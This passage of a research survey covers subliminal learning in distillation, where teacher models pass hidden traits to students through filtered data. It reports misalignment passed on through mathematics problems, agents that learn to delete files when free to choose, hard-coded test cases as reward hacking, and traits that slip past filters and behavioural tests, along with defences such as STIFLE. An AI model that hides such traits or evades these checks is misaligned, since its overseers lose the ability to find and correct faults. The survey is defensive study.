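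The argument does not establish how large the effect is. JΔ could be close to zero on mathematics prompts if the training that caused a fault hardly changed how the teacher does mathematics. A student can also move towards the teacher's weights without picking up all of the teacher's traits. Suppose the teacher was also trained on other things, and the total change in its weights is (1, 2). Its preference for owls is still 1 higher than before. But a student that imitates the teacher's numbers now raises a, so the student's preference for owls falls even as its weights move towards the teacher's. A specialist trained for thousands of steps on many tasks is more like this second teacher.

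The argument also covers only the first step, because J changes as the student learns. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) studies later steps in small networks that recognise handwritten digits. Each network had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher trained on digits using only the first ten. The student started from the same initial weights and trained only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on random noise. Over 100 runs, it recognised an average of 55 per cent of real digits, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

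Kitkana and Arora compared the student's update at each step with the one that would best improve digit recognition. The two were almost at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075, but they pointed slightly the same way on 78 per cent of steps. Removing the part of each update that helped with digits cut accuracy to 10 per cent, so this small but persistent alignment had produced nearly all of what the student learned about digits. The student still matched the extra outputs just as well.

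### Low-rank training and shared weights

Researchers disagree about when subliminal learning occurs in language models. Much of the disagreement is about *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which freezes a model's weights and trains only a correction to them. The correction to each weight matrix is the product of two thin matrices, and its *rank* is the number of independent directions it can have.

Nief and colleagues found that transfer rose and then fell as the rank increased. For wolves, it peaked at rank 32, and at rank 512 the rate was 10.3 per cent, close to the original model's. Training all the weights removed the effect. Transfer also depended on the prompt. By default, Qwen models receive an instruction saying that they are Qwen. Students trained with this instruction but tested without it mentioned wolves in at most 13.1 per cent of answers.

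Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, also found transfer only under low-rank training, and propose a mechanism. An instruction to love cats shifts a model's internal activity in a particular direction. Adding this shift, called a *steering vector*, to a model without the instruction makes that model favour cats too. Fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers shifted the student in a similar direction. Removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers prevented nearly all the transfer, and undoing the shift in the trained student removed more than half of the trait.

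This account could explain why only some traits transfer. Of 16 animals, the four whose vectors didn't change the original model's preferences also failed to transfer. The account could also explain why traits don't transfer between different base models. Besides promoting cats, the vector changes unrelated text in ways that a filter misses and that differ from model to model.

Two later studies challenge these limits. Feng (2026), in *Subliminal learning happens at every rank, given the right learning rate and enough data*, reports transfer at every rank and when training all the weights, provided the learning rate is right and there is enough data. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, also produced transfer by training all the weights of a small model, Pythia-160M, using plain gradient descent, which had failed for Blank and colleagues.

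Tang and colleagues then paired teachers and students that had different initial weights, pretraining data, sizes or architectures. The students trained on filtered numbers, and control students trained on numbers from teachers with no special preference. The table shows how many students gave the target animal a higher probability than every control, and the typical rise in probability among those students.

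| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

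Transfer does not require shared initial weights, but they make it much stronger. In Pythia, the strongest transfer between different models tended to come after long training that damaged the students' general language ability.

Shared weights gave no consistent advantage in on-policy distillation. Students continued ordinary text, a filter removed mentions of the target animal and related words, and the teacher supplied probabilities for the whole vocabulary. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. But the trait is less hidden here than in number sequences, because the loss includes the teacher's probability for "bear" even where the text never mentions one. In a version that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, removing animal names greatly reduced transfer between copies of the same model and left almost none between Pythia-160M and the larger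 Pythia-410M.

Tang and colleagues' results refute the claim of necessity for small models and simple preferences, since one clear counterexample is enough. They do not show how strong the effect is when a developer trains all the weights of a large model. The effect's strength also depends on the trait. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* reports that a preference for one answer letter in multiple-choice tests transferred in seven of eight models, but the shifts ranged from under 0.2 to about ten percentage points.

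### Misalignment passed on through mathematics

In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) most directly test whether a trait's transfer depends on the subject of the training data. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on harmful medical or sports answers, then used the fine-tuned model to teach a fresh copy of the original on either 1,200 varied prompts or 7,500 mathematics problems.

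The table gives the share of the student's answers to medical and sports prompts that a judge model rated coherent but misaligned. The original model's rate was 6.7 per cent, and the teachers averaged 83.3 per cent.

| Training | Varied prompts | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's text | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Off-policy distillation | 71.5% | 31.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |

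Distillation on mathematics transferred much less misalignment than distillation on varied prompts, despite using more examples. On-policy distillation on mathematics still more than tripled the original rate of misalignment, although the student wrote all the solutions itself. When the teacher instead supplied its probabilities on the dataset's reference solutions, which neither model had written, the student's rate was still 21.8 per cent.

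The 6.7 per cent baseline comes from the model before distillation, so mathematics training in general could have caused some of the rise. It is unlikely to have caused most of the rise, because aligned teachers restored alignment in misaligned students with every data source that Askin and colleagues tried.

In one on-policy experiment with varied prompts, a judge removed the student's misaligned answers before each update and kept 80 to 85 per cent of the data, but just as much misalignment transferred as without filtering. On-policy distillation therefore did more than reinforce harmful answers that the student already wrote occasionally.

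Askin and colleagues also varied the teacher and the source of the text separately. The teacher largely determined which subjects and tasks the student became misaligned on, while the text mainly affected how much misalignment transferred. Routing by subject controls the text, so it may weaken this kind of transfer without preventing it.

### Agents that learn to delete files

Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, found a similar effect in agents, which act through software tools. They fine-tuned a teacher model, Llama-3.1-8B, on 150 tasks where the right response was to delete something. The teacher then wrote 400 plans for tasks that called for no deletion, such as reading files or writing reports. They discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or matched one of 25 patterns for words such as "delete", "purge" and "wipe".

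The student trained on what was left, then handled 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file. Two control students had teachers without the habit of deleting. One of those teachers had trained on random harmless tasks, and the other on the original 150 tasks with every destructive action replaced by a reversible one. In the first test below, the models only wrote a plan. In the second, they could take up to eight turns in a simulated environment where their actions had consequences.

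| Model | Plan: destructive action first | Simulation: destructive action first | Simulation: something destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of random-task teacher | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Student of reversible-action teacher | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of deleting teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

Part of the effect in the first test comes from the form of the training data. All the teachers wrote short plans that committed to an action immediately, and their students copied that style. In the simulation, where agents could investigate before acting, the control students chose destructive actions first almost as rarely as the original model, but the student of the deleting teacher still chose them first much more often.

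The results varied widely between training runs, from 8.8 to 59.8 per cent in the first test. Transfer from a Llama teacher to a Qwen student was weaker and less reliable. The rate rose from 16.2 to 25.5 per cent on average, but one of the three students ended up well below the original Qwen model.

Inspecting the data more closely did not reduce transfer. Dang and colleagues had a second model check the filtered plans for any hint of destruction, but it removed only one of 1,200. The student may also have learned from which tasks were missing, because the original filter discarded 39 to 84 per cent of the deleting teacher's plans but almost none of the controls'. This cannot be the whole explanation, because transfer also occurred in larger models whose teachers lost few plans to the filter.

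The students kept most of their general abilities and usually obeyed explicit instructions not to delete. The deletion habit appeared mainly when they were free to choose, so a test that only checks whether a model follows prohibitions would probably miss it.

### Related traits and later generations

The student may not show exactly the same trait as its teacher. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave each teacher one of 30 preferences and measured how much more likely the student became to express each of the 30. A teacher that preferred emerald could raise the probability of green more than that of emerald.

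In 678 of 900 cases, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own, fewer than the 870 expected by chance with 29 other traits. The stronger result is that related traits gained more than unrelated ones in all 30 settings. A developer who tests a student only for the exact fault found in its teacher could therefore miss a similar one.

Mutual distillation repeats the exchange, so it also matters whether a trait fades over successive rounds. Vo and colleagues trained chains of ten students, each on filtered numbers written by the model before it. The first teachers mentioned owls in every answer to questions about choosing an animal. Their students did so in 55.6 per cent of answers, and the tenth generation in 21.1 per cent. The original Qwen2.5-7B mentioned no owls in 300 answers.

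The change inside the models faded more slowly. Vo and colleagues measured how far each model's internal activity had moved from the original model's in the direction associated with owl-loving teachers. The tenth students still showed 56 to 58 per cent of their teachers' shift. Without Qwen's default instruction, these students never mentioned owls, yet part of the shift remained. Adding this remaining shift to the original model, also without the instruction, made it mention owls in 18.9 per cent of its answers. A behavioural test can therefore miss a trait that remains if the test is run in the wrong setting.

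These chains are not representative, because Vo and colleagues chose two of the three first teachers based on how many of their answers passed the filter. Each student in the chains started as a fresh copy of the original model, but specialists in mutual distillation keep their weights from one round to the next, so a trait might build up instead of fading.

### What this suggests for two specialists

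These results may also apply to a safety specialist and a capability specialist that teach each other, but this is an inference. Developers usually start specialists from the same checkpoint because this makes them easier to distil and merge, but it also makes subliminal transfer more likely.

Suppose the capability specialist has weights θ₀ + Δ_C and teaches mathematics to a safety specialist with weights θ₀ + Δ_S. If both changes are small, the one-step argument gives

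δ = η JᵀJ(Δ_C − Δ_S).

The safety specialist again moves towards its teacher, or at least not away from it. It may pick up some of what the capability specialist has learned, including faults unrelated to mathematics, and lose some of the effects of its safety training. Something like this could help explain why Beam's student was less cautious than its alignment teacher.

The effect may be weaker in practice than in these experiments. The researchers deliberately gave most of their teachers one strong trait, and their students usually had no other training to counteract it. Continued training on harmful requests might correct some of the faults a safety specialist picks up. Askin and colleagues found that fine-tuning a misaligned model on aligned examples usually restored alignment broadly, even when those examples covered a different subject or task. Faults are more likely to persist in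 behavior that neither specialist's training covers, such as choosing whether to delete a file or archive it.

By the same mechanism, aligned teachers restored alignment through unrelated data, so a safety specialist might improve the capability specialist's behaviour well beyond the prompts it teaches.

### Remedies

Most remedies require the developer to know which trait to look for. Schrodi and colleagues left out the tokens on which teachers with different traits would disagree. Another remedy is to remove the steering vector. A third, a form of inoculation prompting, is to include the instruction that gave the teacher its trait in the student's training prompts. Kitkana and Arora's correction also depends on this knowledge, because it uses labelled digits to work out which part of each update to remove.

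They also tested *liminal training*, which does not require knowing the trait. It holds the student close to its starting model early on, then gradually relaxes the constraint. The method had reduced transfer in small language models, but in the digit experiment it lowered accuracy only from 55 to 49 per cent. Learning sped up again as the constraint relaxed.

A remedy should also preserve what the developer wants the student to learn. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) tests defences on data that carries both a useful ability and an unwanted trait, and judges them by the trade-off between the two. It also studies the subliminal transfer of hidden behaviours such as hard-coding test cases, a form of reward hacking.

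Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, propose a way to find a trait that nobody has identified. In their method, STIFLE, one teacher writes datasets for several different tasks. The developer trains a separate copy of the base model on each dataset and records the change in its weights. A trait that affects everything the teacher writes should change the weights in much the same way each time, whereas a skill should matter more for some tasks than for others. STIFLE estimates the direction of the trait as

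û ∝ S⁻¹Δ̄,

where Δ̄ is the average weight change and S is the matrix of variances and covariances across datasets.

Suppose training on three datasets moves the weights by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 in the direction of a trait, and by 2, 5 and 2 in the direction of a skill. The averages are 1 and 3, so the average change points mostly towards the skill. But the variances are about 0.0067 and 2. Dividing each average by its variance gives 150 for the trait and 1.5 for the skill, so the estimate points almost entirely towards the trait.

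Egan and colleagues tested STIFLE on Qwen2.5-7B with teachers that preferred particular animals. For each task, they estimated the trait's direction from nine other tasks and subtracted it from the student's weight change. Subtracting the right amount removed the preference with almost no loss in task performance. Subtracting far too much made the student mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, which could reveal an unknown trait to the developer.

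STIFLE always returns a direction, even when there is no trait to find, and it might give wrong results for specialists. A mathematics specialist's way of reasoning could help with every task and so look like a trait. Reward hacking could be harder to detect because STIFLE assumes that the trait is unrelated to how much each dataset draws on a skill, but a hack may be most useful on particular coding tasks. In mutual distillation, the developer would also have to repeat the procedure as the teachers changed.

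Using unrelated base models offers only partial protection. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, number sequences transferred preferences much less strongly between different models. Ordinary text may transfer them more easily. In *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, Draganov and colleagues (2025) used normal-looking text to pass positive attitudes towards Catholicism, New York City and Stalin between model families.

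Unrelated models can also be worse teachers, as Ma and colleagues found when they replaced their mathematics specialist with a larger outside model. With unrelated specialists, the developer could no longer merge their weights, and comparing their probabilities would be harder if the models split text into different tokens.
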